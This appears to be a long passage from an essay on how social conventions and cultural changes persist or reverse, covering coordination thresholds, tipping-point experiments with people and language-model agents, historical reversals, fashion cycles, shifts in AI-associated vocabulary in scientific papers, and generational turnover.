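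If a share p of a woman's correspondents write plainly, her expected benefit is 1.5p from writing plainly and 1 − p from writing formally. So she gains by switching to plain letters only once more than 40% of her correspondents have switched.

Suppose that AI systems make up a share f of everyone's correspondents and accept only formal letters, because they were trained on old letters. If a share h of people have switched to plain letters, only (1 − f)h of her correspondents accept one. She gains by switching only if this share exceeds 0.4, so h must exceed 0.4/(1 − f). With f = 0.3, more than 57% of people must switch before she gains by joining them. With f = 0.6 or above, she gains nothing by switching even if everyone else has.

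The result depends on AI systems never changing, which is the weakest assumption in the example. The table compares this assumption with two alternatives. Each percentage is the share of people who must already have switched before another person gains by switching too.

| AI share of correspondents | AI accepts only formal letters | AI accepts both styles | AI accepts only plain letters |
|---|---|---|---|
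| None | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 30% | 57% | 31% | 14% |
| 60% | Even 100% is not enough | 10% | 0% |

Developers can retrain a model overnight or change its instructions, which is far quicker than teaching a generation of typists a new keyboard layout. Chatbots also tend to reply in whatever language a user writes in. If these examples are typical, AI makes conventions easier to change.

A company still needs a reason to alter its systems. If it waits for its customers to change their habits while they wait for its software to accept the new style, the formal letter survives. Old software can also stay in use for years after updates stop. People can't solve the problem just by switching together if AI systems keep to the old style. With f = 0.3, the average gain would rise from 1 to only 1.05 if everyone switched at once. If f were above a third, everyone would be worse off than before until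 the AI systems changed as well.

The last column of the table raises a different worry, that a company whose systems made up more than 40% of everyone's correspondents could end the formal letter by changing one setting, whether or not people disliked it.

### How small groups overturn a convention

A minority far smaller than 40% can sometimes change a convention if some of its members hold out for the new one at a loss to themselves. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs and both typed a name for a face in a photograph. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on one name.

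The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. When confederates made up less than 25% of the group, on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up between 25% and 31%, most of the others adopted it. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between the new name failing and catching on.

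A quarter of a group can be enough to change a convention because people judge by a limited number of recent encounters. Suppose someone remembers her last 12 partners and switches if more than half of them used the new name. If 15% of partners use it, the chance that she switches is less than one in a thousand. At 25%, it is about 1.4%. Each person who switches makes others more likely to switch. Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% threshold is not universal, and their theoretical model gives a higher one when people have longer memories. The people in the experiment also had no reason to be attached to the old name, as they might be to a hymn or a way of addressing their parents.

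AI systems can form conventions of their own. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 AI agents play a similar game, choosing from ten letters instead of names. Each agent gained 100 points for a match, lost 50 for a mismatch and could see only its last five encounters. The instructions did not mention a wider group. The researchers tested four language models released in 2023 and 2024, one at a time. With every model the agents settled on a single letter, and with three of the four this took no more than about 15 rounds.

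The agents also favoured some letters over others. When they could choose only Q or M, agents with no memory of earlier rounds picked each about equally often, but the groups settled on M more often than Q. The preference emerged from how agents responded to particular sequences of matches and mismatches, so a developer who tested one agent alone could miss it.

The researchers then added agents that never changed their choice. The share of these agents needed to overturn a group's convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. In a group of 48, 2% is a single agent. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured letter without any such agents.

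Critics have objected that behaviour like this is indistinguishable from data leakage, in which models repeat what they have read about such games. Ashery and co-authors responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). Leakage might explain why the agents agreed, but it explains their preference for M less well, because the standard theory gives both letters an equal chance.

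These results make it unlikely that AI systems would keep every old convention in place. The systems might instead drift towards conventions that suit the models, or towards whatever a determined operator wants. In Centola's experiment, a committed minority had to make up at least a quarter of the group to overturn a convention. An operator could cheaply fill that share of an online forum with AI agents, either to revive an old practice or to get rid of it.

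### Two fast reversals

In a 1955 referendum, 83% of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left, even though Sweden's neighbours drove on the right and most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left. Parliament approved a change to driving on the right anyway in 1963, and drivers across the country switched sides at 5 a.m. on Sunday, 3 September 1967.

Sweden's government paid most of the cost of switching to right-hand driving, according to D. M. Baldwin's *Sweden changes to right-hand driving*. The Adam Smith Institute's *When Sweden switched driving lanes* reports that the country needed more than 1,000 new buses and modified another 8,000 so that passengers could get off on the correct side. But after the switch, the government did not need to keep persuading people to drive on the right, because a driver who went back to the left would only have caused a crash.

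Foot-binding in China did not end on a single date. For centuries, parents in much of the country wrapped their daughters' feet tightly enough to bend and break the bones. They knew how much it hurt, but a girl with natural feet might not find a husband. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that this made foot-binding a convention that no family could safely abandon alone.

From the 1870s, missionaries and later Chinese reformers founded societies whose members publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The pledge about sons was crucial because it gave other members' daughters possible husbands. In one rural county south of Beijing, a 1929 survey found that about 99% of women over forty had bound feet, but no girls under ten did.

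Other changes probably helped the pledges end foot-binding. The imperial court spoke out against it in 1902, and the new republic banned it in 1912. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates have argued that bound feet kept young girls sitting at spinning and other handwork, and that cheap factory thread removed this reason for the practice. Foot-binding continued for decades in some remote districts.

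Sweden needed an authority that everyone would obey, a common date and public money. The Chinese families could begin without any of these, as long as enough of them lived near each other for their children to marry one another. A group that wants to keep doing something without AI may also need only enough members to provide what each would otherwise lose, such as friends for their children or customers for their work.

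### What it costs to opt out of AI

Kulveit and colleagues warn that avoiding AI will put people at a disadvantage. They do not measure this disadvantage, but a 2023 study of American college students by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues measured something similar for social media. TikTok users wanted about $59 to leave the app for four weeks while others stayed, but would on average have paid about $28 to have the students around them leave along with them. Many were using TikTok largely because others did. A college could learn from such figures that a joint break from the app would be popular, even though almost nobody was leaving.

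Schools are well suited to such agreements because they are small and have someone in charge. A pupil who writes her own essays may get lower marks than classmates who use AI. If the school has everyone write essays in class without AI, she is no longer at a disadvantage. Friends can also agree to plan a holiday without AI assistants.

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep people closely in charge of decisions to lose business to firms that hand more over to AI. Even if every firm in a trade agreed to do without AI, each could often still gain by secretly using it, whereas a Swedish driver had nothing to gain by staying on the old side of the road after the switch. An agreement between firms therefore needs continuing enforcement, by a law or a professional body with inspectors, and customers who benefit from lower prices may oppose it.

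Expectations can make this worse. David pointed out that one technology can beat another merely because buyers expect it to. Similarly, Kulveit and colleagues describe how people who expect AI to take over a task stop learning to do it, which gives employers more reason to use AI. A public commitment to keep hiring people for the task could help, if trainees believed it.

Some people cannot opt out even if they accept the disadvantages. Puffert describes farmers who want to control pests with predatory insects but can't, because pesticide drifts over from neighbouring fields and kills the insects. Similarly, a person who refuses AI may find that her doctor, her bank and her newspaper all use it. She can still write her own letters, but she can't avoid AI entirely unless many other people cooperate.

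Technology can also make it easier to differ from the majority. David mentions that the Apple IIc, a home computer of the 1980s, had a switch that changed its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak. AI translation could let a small firm keep its records in Welsh while its foreign customers read them in English. The firm would then rely on AI instead of a common language, which would suit people who care more about using Welsh than about avoiding reliance on AI.

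### When people do not want to switch

The keyboard also shows that a convention can last even when coordination is no longer the obstacle. Most computers and phones now let people choose their own layout, and someone who types on her own laptop can switch even if nobody else does. Yet most people still use QWERTY. They may think the gain is too small to justify the practice, or they may like what they know. Either way, a national agreement to adopt Dvorak would do little for them.

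To find out whether convention or preference sustains a practice, one can ask people privately whether they would give it up alone, and whether they would if everyone else did. People who would change only with others need a way to coordinate, such as an agreed date, a pledge or a law. Coordination will not help with people who would refuse in both cases, because they do not want the change. Asking privately matters because people who follow a convention reluctantly may hide their reluctance, and each may believe that the others are content.

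People's opinions of a convention can change after they switch to it. Popular Science reports that 57% of Swedes viewed driving on the right favourably after the change. Their earlier vote against it had partly reflected familiarity with driving on the left and dread of the disruption. Some people who say they could not do without an AI assistant might likewise change their minds after a year in which nobody around them used one.

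But shared experience does not always change people's minds. Few eastern Germans went back to church once they were free to, and few would have signed a public pledge to do so.

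## Countercultures and fashion

When people want to undo a change, they sometimes organise against it, as Chinese families did against foot-binding. A change can also fade without a campaign, because people tire of what has become common. Opposition and boredom are easy to confuse. For example, two novelists might both avoid chatbots, one on principle and the other because chatbot prose has become a cliché. The first would refuse to use them even if they wrote beautifully, but the second might go back to them once they wrote in a fresher style.

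### Movements against industry

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. Many of them did not object to machinery itself. The stocking-makers of Nottinghamshire had worked on knitting frames for generations, and they mainly attacked employers who used the frames to make shoddy stockings or paid less than the customary rate. In Yorkshire, the men who finished woollen cloth by hand destroyed the shearing frames that were replacing them. Some Nottinghamshire employers raised their rates for a time. But Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent thousands of soldiers to the affected counties, and within a generation machines had taken over cloth finishing.

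Farm labourers had more success in 1830, when they destroyed hundreds of threshing machines across southern and eastern England. The machines had taken away winter work that many families depended on. The authorities hanged 19 of the rioters and sent nearly 500 to Australia, yet the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Labour was so cheap that farmers had gained little from the machines, and they had reason to fear more arson. But steam-powered threshing was spreading by the middle of the century.

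The Romantic poets objected more broadly to valuing land and people only for what they produced. William Wordsworth campaigned in 1844 against a railway to Windermere, in the Lake District, but it opened three years later. Readers of Romantic poetry, however, learned to admire mountains that earlier travellers had often found ugly, and their taste eventually influenced the law. In 1883 a campaign led by a clergyman, Hardwicke Rawnsley, defeated a plan for a slate railway through the district. Rawnsley later helped found the National Trust, and the Lake District became a national park in 1951. Manchester kept its mills throughout, and from 1894 it took water from a Lake District valley that it had flooded despite protests.

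William Morris and the Arts and Crafts movement complained that factories had broken work into dull fragments and filled homes with ugly goods. Morris revived dyeing with indigo and other plants by studying old manuals and experimenting with a Staffordshire dyer. The society he co-founded in 1877 to protect old buildings from heavy-handed restoration still advises on historic buildings. But handwork was expensive, and Morris was unhappy that he mostly served the rich. The designer C. R. Ashbee moved his Guild of Handicraft from London to the Cotswolds in 1902, and it failed within a few years, partly because shops sold similar metalwork made more cheaply by machine. One of its silversmiths stayed in the Cotswolds, where his family's workshop is still in business.

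In the 1960s and 1970s, perhaps a million Americans moved to the countryside to grow their own food. This back-to-the-land movement rejected consumerism, city life and farming with synthetic chemicals. Most of its members had never farmed, and many gave up within a few years because they ran out of money or the work exhausted them. Those who stayed helped create a market for organic food, and in 1990 Congress ordered national standards for it. Organic food now makes up about 6% of American food sales, and farmers still use conventional methods on nearly all the country's farmland.

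None of these movements reversed mechanisation. The labourers of 1830 delayed the spread of one machine, and the later movements kept industry out of particular valleys, workshops and fields. Where their gains lasted, a law, a well-funded institution or paying customers usually sustained them. Reversal therefore remained possible on a small scale. Someone who wants plant-dyed cloth today can buy it or learn to make it, although nearly all cloth comes from factories.

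AI-made culture may be easier to refuse than factory cloth was. A poor family in 1830 that gave up machine-made cotton would have had fewer clothes, while a listener who gives up AI-made songs still has more human music than she could ever hear. AI is harder to refuse where it saves people hours of work, as it does with reports and job applications.

### Why popular things go out of fashion

In the early 1900s, the German sociologist Georg Simmel described fashion as a way to satisfy both the wish to belong to a group by imitating it and the opposing wish to stand apart from others. He argued that the upper classes adopt a style, the people below them copy it, and the upper classes then drop it because it no longer sets them apart. If Simmel is right, AI should quickly make some of its own products, such as elaborate illustrations, unfashionable because anyone can have them for free.

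Simmel's account explains fads better than it explains lasting favourites. Acerbi, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2012), in *The Logic of Fashion Cycles*, simulated a population in which people copy those of higher status and abandon what those of lower status have. Things that became popular quickly also lost popularity quickly, as first names and dog breeds do in real records. But the simulation could not produce lasting favourites, such as the name Mary or a classic tie knot, because high-status people dropped each thing as soon as it became common.

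Acerbi and colleagues got more realistic results by letting people copy each other's preferences as well as possessions. Suppose a liking for long coats spreads through a town, and people who like them start buying them. Once long coats are common, the most influential people are those who wear one without caring much about coats. They rarely change their clothes to match anyone else's, so others have longer to copy them. Their indifference spreads, and eventually people stop wearing the coats, even though nobody is trying to set themselves apart.

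The best-known evidence on the speed of such cycles comes from *How adoption speed affects the abandonment of cultural tastes* (Berger and Le Mens, 2009), which studied more than a century of first names in France and the United States. Names are useful here because new technology does not make them obsolete and nobody advertises them. Knowledge at Wharton reports that a name that reached the same popularity 10% faster also declined 12.5% faster. Charlene, Kristi and Tricia each peaked at about 0.2% of girls born in the United States. Charlene took roughly forty years to reach its peak and declined the most slowly, while Tricia rose sharply around 1970 and was less popular than the other two by 1980. Parents also gave the fast-rising names to fewer children in total.

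The researchers then asked 661 expectant parents how likely they were to choose each of 30 names. The parents saw no popularity figures, but they were less keen on names that had recently risen sharply, apparently because they expected those names to be short-lived fads.

The same pattern could have other explanations. Two critics argued that a fast-rising name runs out of people who might choose it, but Berger and Le Mens (2009) replied that this does not fit baby names, since new parents arrive every year. In *You Name It*, Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012) treat a name as something like an infection that spreads with a delay and leaves a memory. In their model, names rise and fall at similar speeds even if parents don't worry about fads.

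Researchers can also draw wrong conclusions by studying only things that were once popular. Denrell and Kovács (2015), in *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, avoided this by tracking all 662,868 words that first appeared in the *New York Times* between 1990 and 2006, including misspellings. Most never caught on, and 67% of those that reached ten or more mentions in a year later fell to zero. Denrell and Kovács also found that restricting the sample to once-popular words exaggerates how much a recent rise adds to later popularity. Researchers can therefore infer little about what usually happens from a single word that rose and fell.

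If the findings about names also apply to AI-made culture, its rapid spread is not evidence that it will last. Berger limits the argument, however, to things that people use to express who they are. People do not abandon disk drives because their neighbours own them. AI-written wedding speeches might become embarrassing, as faddish names do, but software that sorts email probably will not.

Changes in fashion also rarely bring back the previous style. Parents who tired of Tricia moved on to Jessica and Ashley rather than returning to Mildred, a popular name in their grandparents' day. People who abandon a style that AI made common may likewise adopt another new one, possibly with AI's help.

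### How "delve" rose and fell

Researchers can track such a cycle unusually precisely through vocabulary, because chatbots use some words far more often than people do. The most famous is "delve", which was rare in scientific papers before 2023. In March and April 2024, researchers published lists of these words, and people began to treat the words as signs that a text came from AI.

Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million papers that scientists posted online between 2018 and 2024. "Delve", "intricate" and several other words that had been listed as typical of ChatGPT became rarer from April 2024. "Significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising. Geng and Trotta think that many authors kept using AI but removed the words that might give them away. "Significant" is too ordinary to arouse suspicion, and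 the paper that had singled it out attracted less attention.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period. It analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the main conference on how people interact with computers. The table shows how often two of the AI-associated words appeared and how easy the papers were to read, on a standard scale where lower scores mean harder text.

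| Measure | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delve" per 10,000 words | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| "Underscore" per 10,000 words | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.23 |
| Reading ease | 29.2 | 26.5 | 18.6 |

Use of "delve" returned to its old level within two years, but the prose kept getting denser. Authors used longer words and packed more into each noun phrase, writing "user interface adaptation" instead of "adaptation of the user interface", for example. Reading ease fell more between 2025 and 2026 than in the whole period from 1982 to 2020.

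AI probably did not start this trend. Kosch and colleagues date the shift towards longer words to 2021, in papers submitted more than two years before ChatGPT came out. CHI also abolished its page limits that year, and the number of papers has since more than doubled, which brought in new authors. The sharp fall in 2026 is based on a single year's papers. Kosch and colleagues conclude that AI sped up an existing trend. They also found that the papers' vocabulary became more varied, contrary to the common fear that AI makes everyone write alike.

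Most words that became more common in scientific papers after 2022 have not followed the path of "delve", which rose and then dropped. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14,484 common English words in 2.5 million papers, rather than only words already suspected of AI influence. After 2022, 796 words became significantly more common and had not clearly fallen by 2025, while only 71 rose and then dropped. Some of the 796 may still go out of fashion. Another 199 words declined, including plain ones such as "good" and "happen". On most other measures, such as the variety of vocabulary and the use of scientific terms, the papers largely continued trends from before 2022.

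In engineering papers, one set of favoured words is replacing another. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, tracked 31 words associated with AI in the abstracts of engineering articles. Their combined frequency peaked at 58 per 10,000 words in June 2025 and fell to 52 by December, still nearly twice the level expected from the trend before ChatGPT. In the second half of 2025, "crucial" fell by 21% and "showcase" by 34%, while "robust" rose by 32% and "paradigm" by 78%.

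### Whether the writers changed or the models did

Kosch and colleagues doubt that authors caused the decline of "delve" and think it more likely that newer models stopped producing the word. The table gives this some support. "Underscore" kept rising even after researchers had publicly identified it as a sign of AI writing too, which is odd if authors were checking their drafts against the lists.

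Dashes are another well-known sign of AI writing. CHI papers used 2.08 dashes per 1,000 words in 2026, up from 1.21 in 2025 and more than in any earlier year. Authors who wanted to hide their use of AI would presumably have removed them. This is again a single year's figure, and a change in how the publisher prepared the papers may have contributed to the increase.

Geng and Trotta argue from the timing that people writing papers did change their behavior. "Delve" began to decline in April 2024, before OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-4o, in May, and papers written with a new model would have taken a while to appear. But OpenAI had put an updated version of the previous model into ChatGPT that April and advertised its writing as less verbose, so the timing does not rule out a change in the models.

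Evidence from Korean also suggests that the models drive these changes in vocabulary. In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, Lee (2026) found that one Korean verb meaning "suggest" appears in 21% of abstracts from 2026, compared with about 5% predicted from earlier trends. Lee also had five AI models from three providers write more than 1,400 Korean abstracts. The words a model favoured depended more on when it was released than on which company made it. For example, a Korean model from late 2024 used the words that had peaked in real abstracts that year. Five models are too few to settle whether models drive the changes, but they show that favoured words can change without authors deciding to change them.

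Bekkerman and colleagues consider the fall of "delve" consistent with both explanations, and Cokyasar cannot separate them in the engineering data. Both probably contributed. Authors could delete the word as soon as they heard it was suspicious, while a change in the models would affect even authors who had never heard this.

Scientists' use of AI can grow even while "delve" declines. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates that a growing share of astronomy papers are written with a language model's help, while the traces it leaves in each paper are getting fainter. Readers who judged by "delve" alone would have wrongly concluded that AI writing was disappearing.

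AI may also weaken the process Simmel described, in which a fashionable minority stays ahead because imitation takes time. If essayists distinguished themselves with short, blunt sentences and odd jokes, AI companies could train a model to write that way within months. People who want to show that they did something themselves may then need evidence other than style, such as performing live or letting others watch them work.

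### What people say about AI and what they do

In Gallup's 2026 survey of Americans aged 14 to 29, 22% felt excited about AI, down from 36% a year earlier, and 31% felt angry about it, up from 22%. But about half used AI at least once a week, slightly more than the year before.

Older Americans are wary too. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In the same survey, 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, and 16% expected it to make them better. Yet OpenAI reports that more than a billion people worldwide use ChatGPT every week.

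People can hold both attitudes without contradiction. Some students may use AI mainly because their classmates do, as many did with TikTok. Others may dislike the AI companies but find their products too convenient to give up, and a movement would have more trouble recruiting this second group. A survey about feelings cannot distinguish the two groups or show whether young people will feel the same way at forty.

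Many people also don't know when they are using something made by AI. In 2024 the philosophers Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed readers poems by well-known poets and by ChatGPT. The readers identified the source correctly only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. People who dislike AI poetry in principle can hardly avoid it if they can't recognise it.

Labels are one response to this problem. In 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, began certifying books as "Human Authored", and the makers of the television series *Pluribus* stated in its credits that humans had made it. The music streaming service Deezer instead identifies AI-made tracks and lets listeners filter them out. Book certification relies largely on the author's word, because no test can reliably show that a person wrote a given page. If the label helped to sell books, authors would have more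 reason to claim it falsely.

Sales of older media show that a large minority of people will pay to avoid the most convenient option. Americans bought about 44 million new vinyl records in 2024, up from about one million in 2006. AI did not cause this revival, which began fifteen years before ChatGPT, and many people who buy records also use streaming services. Vinyl is therefore a better guide to how far a backlash against AI might go than to whether one is happening. Records came back as a profitable luxury, and the pressing plants and turntable makers survived, but most listening stayed online, and streaming brought in 84% of the American recorded-music industry's revenue in 2024.

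### When companies sell the alternative

A counterculture that attracts customers also attracts companies. Large food manufacturers bought many of the organic brands that small producers had started, and supermarkets introduced their own. This gave thousands of farmers a reason to keep farming without synthetic chemicals, but it also reduced the organic movement's aims to what an inspector can check. A farm qualifies as organic by following rules on matters such as fertiliser, pesticides and animal feed, regardless of who owns it.

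"Human-made" labels might let novelists and illustrators charge enough to go on working, and so keep their skills in use. But a label that certifies who wrote the sentences does not show whether a chatbot suggested the plot. Publishers could also use the labels to sell human-made novels to people who care about the difference and AI-made ones to everyone else. Readers who could afford human-made books would still have them, but most of what people read might continue to change, much as handmade furniture survived for the wealthy while everyone else bought from factories.

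Absorption is less of a threat to a movement that wants a rule than to one that wants a product. A school phone ban, or a law requiring companies to disclose AI-made advertisements, applies even to people who never joined the campaign. Rules of this kind protected the Lake District, but they took more than a century from Wordsworth's first complaints. People who want such rules for AI would have to move much faster to affect their own children.

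### Organising on platforms that use AI

Earlier countercultures had their own printers, shops and meeting places. Opponents of AI mostly meet on platforms that use AI to decide what each person sees, and many of the owners also sell AI products. In December 2022, illustrators covered ArtStation, a website where they show their work to employers, with images protesting against AI art. According to the games site Kotaku, ArtStation hid some of the protest images. It also introduced a tag artists could use to forbid AI companies from training on their work, so the protest had some effect even on a site the artists did not control.

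Platforms can weaken a movement without hiding it. Their ranking systems generally promote posts that hold people's attention, which angry posts about AI can do very well. This helps a movement become known, but the systems may show the posts mostly to people who already agree, and they reward another angry post more than the dull work of running a workshop or drafting a school policy. AI can also copy a movement's look almost at once. Advertisers took years to adopt the torn lettering of punk fanzines, but an image generator can imitate a new poster style the day after it appears.

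People can move to a platform of their own, but the move is hard to sustain. When artists learned in 2024 that Meta was using public Instagram posts to train AI, many joined Cara, a small site that bans AI-generated images from its portfolios. Cara grew from 40,000 users to more than 600,000 in about a week, and its founder received a bill of about $96,000 for the extra computing. Many of the artists kept their Instagram accounts because their customers were still there.

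A movement can also organise in person. In Brooklyn, teenagers who had given up smartphones founded the Luddite Club and met on Sundays in a park to read, draw and talk. People could find them without going through a ranking system. But clubs of this kind recruit slowly, and the Luddite Club became widely known only after the *New York Times* wrote about it in 2022 and people shared the article on the platforms its members had left.

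## Generational turnover

The teenagers in the Luddite Club decided to live differently from their friends. A society can also change without anyone deciding to, because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. Sociologists call this cohort replacement. A cohort is everyone born in the same year or few years. The classic account is a 1965 essay by the demographer Norman Ryder, reprinted as Ryder (1985), *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change*. Ryder called the process "demographic metabolism". He thought new cohorts may threaten a society's stability but also give it the opportunity to transform itself.

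Suppose a country has sixty equal cohorts of adults, one for each age from 18 to 77, and 80% of every cohort think it is rude to send a condolence letter written by AI. From now on, only 30% of each new cohort think so, and nobody changes their mind. Each year a new cohort replaces the oldest one, so the share of adults who think it is rude falls by 50/60, or 0.83, percentage points. It reaches 50% after 36 years and 30% after 60.

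Now suppose that after 36 years, 80% of each new cohort again hold the old view. Support does not rise for another 24 years, because the people dying in those years are the last of the original adults, 80% of whom also held the view.

| Year | Adults who came of age before the change | Support if new cohorts stay at 30% | Support if new cohorts return to 80% after year 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
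| 36 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 0% | 30% | 50% |
| 96 | 0% | 30% | 80% |

The change is fully reversible, but none of the original adults live to see the reversal completed. For them it was irreversible.

### How often adults change their minds

The example assumes that adults never change their minds, and on many questions this is roughly true. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used a survey that interviewed the same Americans three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. They compared two descriptions of how people arrive at an answer:

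Active updating: answer now = previous answer + new influences

Settled disposition: answer now = stable baseline + temporary influences

If people update their views, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does, because it reflects whatever changed their minds after the first. If they have a stable baseline instead, both answers should predict the third equally well.

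Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the 183 attitudes and behaviours they tested, and only a little on most of the others. For example, when the survey asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If these changes were slips or passing moods, about half of the 257 would repeat the new answer in the third interview. The actual number was 147, only 18 more than half, so less than 1% of the whole sample seem to have changed their minds for good. That share did not exceed 5% on any question.

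Some views were still forming in early adulthood. For instance, people showed signs of updating their views on whether others can be trusted only until the age of 30. Older people changed more on a few questions, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people may not think about seriously until their own parents are old.

Adults could change more than these results first suggest. If 1% of people change their minds every two years, all in the same direction, that adds up to about 10% in twenty years. The method also misses shifts that move everyone the same distance at once, which a chatbot used by most of the population might cause. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which draws on six longer-running panels, argues that early experience has lasting effects but that people can still change later, particularly after major life transitions.

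### Same-sex marriage

Views on gay rights were the most striking exception in Kiley and Vaisey's data, with evidence that people changed their views on all six questions. Support for legalising marijuana also grew quickly in those years, but mainly because younger cohorts replaced older ones.

Support for legal same-sex marriage among American adults rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). If the adult population consisted of sixty equal cohorts and one were replaced each year, about 43% of adults would be replaced in 26 years. Even if every adult who died had opposed same-sex marriage and every new adult supported it, turnover alone would have raised support only to about 70%. Neither condition is close to true, so millions of people must have changed their minds. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*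 (Lee and Mutz, 2018), which followed the same people between 2008 and 2016, also describes the change as too rapid for generational replacement to be the only cause.

Researchers can also estimate the two effects from surveys that question different people each time. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021) did this in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* for the share of Americans who see nothing wrong with sexual relations between adults of the same sex. That share rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. They fitted a straight-line equation that predicts a person's answer from their birth year and the survey year. They estimated the effect of turnover as the birth-year coefficient times the change in respondents' average birth year, and the effect of people changing their minds as the survey-year coefficient times the length of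 the period. The table gives both effects in percentage points.

| Period | People changing their minds | Turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |

Before 1991 the two effects almost cancelled out. Younger cohorts were more accepting than those they replaced, but existing cohorts became less accepting, so national polls showed little movement. The estimates are approximate, partly because opinion does not change linearly. The method also cannot isolate the effect of growing older. Age is the survey year minus the birth year, so no survey can compare people who differ in only one of the three.

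Changes of mind can also reverse a trend faster than turnover can. Gallup reports that support for same-sex marriage had slipped to 65% by May 2026, and that among Republicans it fell from 55% in 2022 to 37%. Only about one adult in fifteen is replaced in four years, so turnover can hardly explain an 18-point fall. But some of the fall may come from people joining or leaving the party rather than changing their minds.

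### Whether science advances by funerals

The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific truths win because their opponents die and "a new generation grows up that is familiar with it". Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They identified 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had recently published, and compared them with similar subfields whose leading scientists had not died.

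After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years, newcomers had fully offset the decline. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to be among the most cited.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that star scientists had used their influence over grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Instead, outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in her own field. In some subfields, particularly close-knit ones, the star's collaborators may have kept discouraging outsiders after her death.

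This supports only part of Planck's claim. The newcomers were mostly researchers from other fields, who were not necessarily young, and earlier studies had found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas. The deaths removed a dominant person from each field, so a field could get some of the same benefit by limiting how long anyone leads it.

### What a generation takes with it

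Generational turnover can bring progress by removing people who hold on to an error, as Planck's remark suggests. It also removes the last people who remember an alternative. Americans who remember polio wards from before the 1955 vaccine, for example, are now in their seventies or older. When they die, parents deciding whether to vaccinate a child will be able to ask fewer people who have seen the disease.

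Young people also do not always move further in the direction their elders were heading. PRRI's *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States* reports that support for same-sex marriage has grown steadily among older Americans but not among those under 30. Forecasters who expected young people to keep shifting opinion in the same direction would have been wrong.

People who never knew an earlier state of the world may also fail to notice that anything is missing. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of his colleagues treated the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal and measured losses from there. He called this shifting baseline syndrome. If stocks shrink by 1% a year, a fisherman sees them fall by about a quarter over a thirty-year career. His granddaughter, who retires sixty years after him, also sees a fall of about a quarter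 over her career, although by then the stocks have shrunk by 60% since he started.

Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues found this pattern when they interviewed fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California. They reported in 2005 that old fishers named five times as many depleted species as young ones did. A good record can correct the baseline, but only if somebody looks at it. In Florida, the marine biologist Loren McClenachan compared decades of photographs of tourists posing with their catches. She estimated that the average trophy fish had shrunk from about 20 kilograms in the 1950s to just over 2 in 2007, though the tourists in the later pictures looked just as pleased.

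Shifting baselines weaken people's desire to reverse a change more than their ability to reverse it. A young fisher who has never seen a large grouper can still read about one and fish more carefully, but she has less reason to feel that she has lost something. Cultural baselines can shift in the same way. Someone who has only ever received AI-written condolence letters may find them perfectly kind. But some people come to want things from before their time, as young buyers of vinyl records show. People can also grow up with a technology and still be unhappy with it, as many young Americans' anger about AI suggests.

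### Children who grow up with chatbots

In autumn 2025, 64% of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they used chatbots, and about three in ten used them daily, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers and their parents reported by Courthouse News. Pew found that 57% had used chatbots to look for information and 54% for help with schoolwork. Fewer had used them for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%).

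Heavy reliance on chatbots for schoolwork was also uncommon. The California School Boards Association's *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help* cites Pew's finding that 10% of teenagers used chatbots for help with all or most of their schoolwork, 21% for some, 23% for a little and 45% for none.

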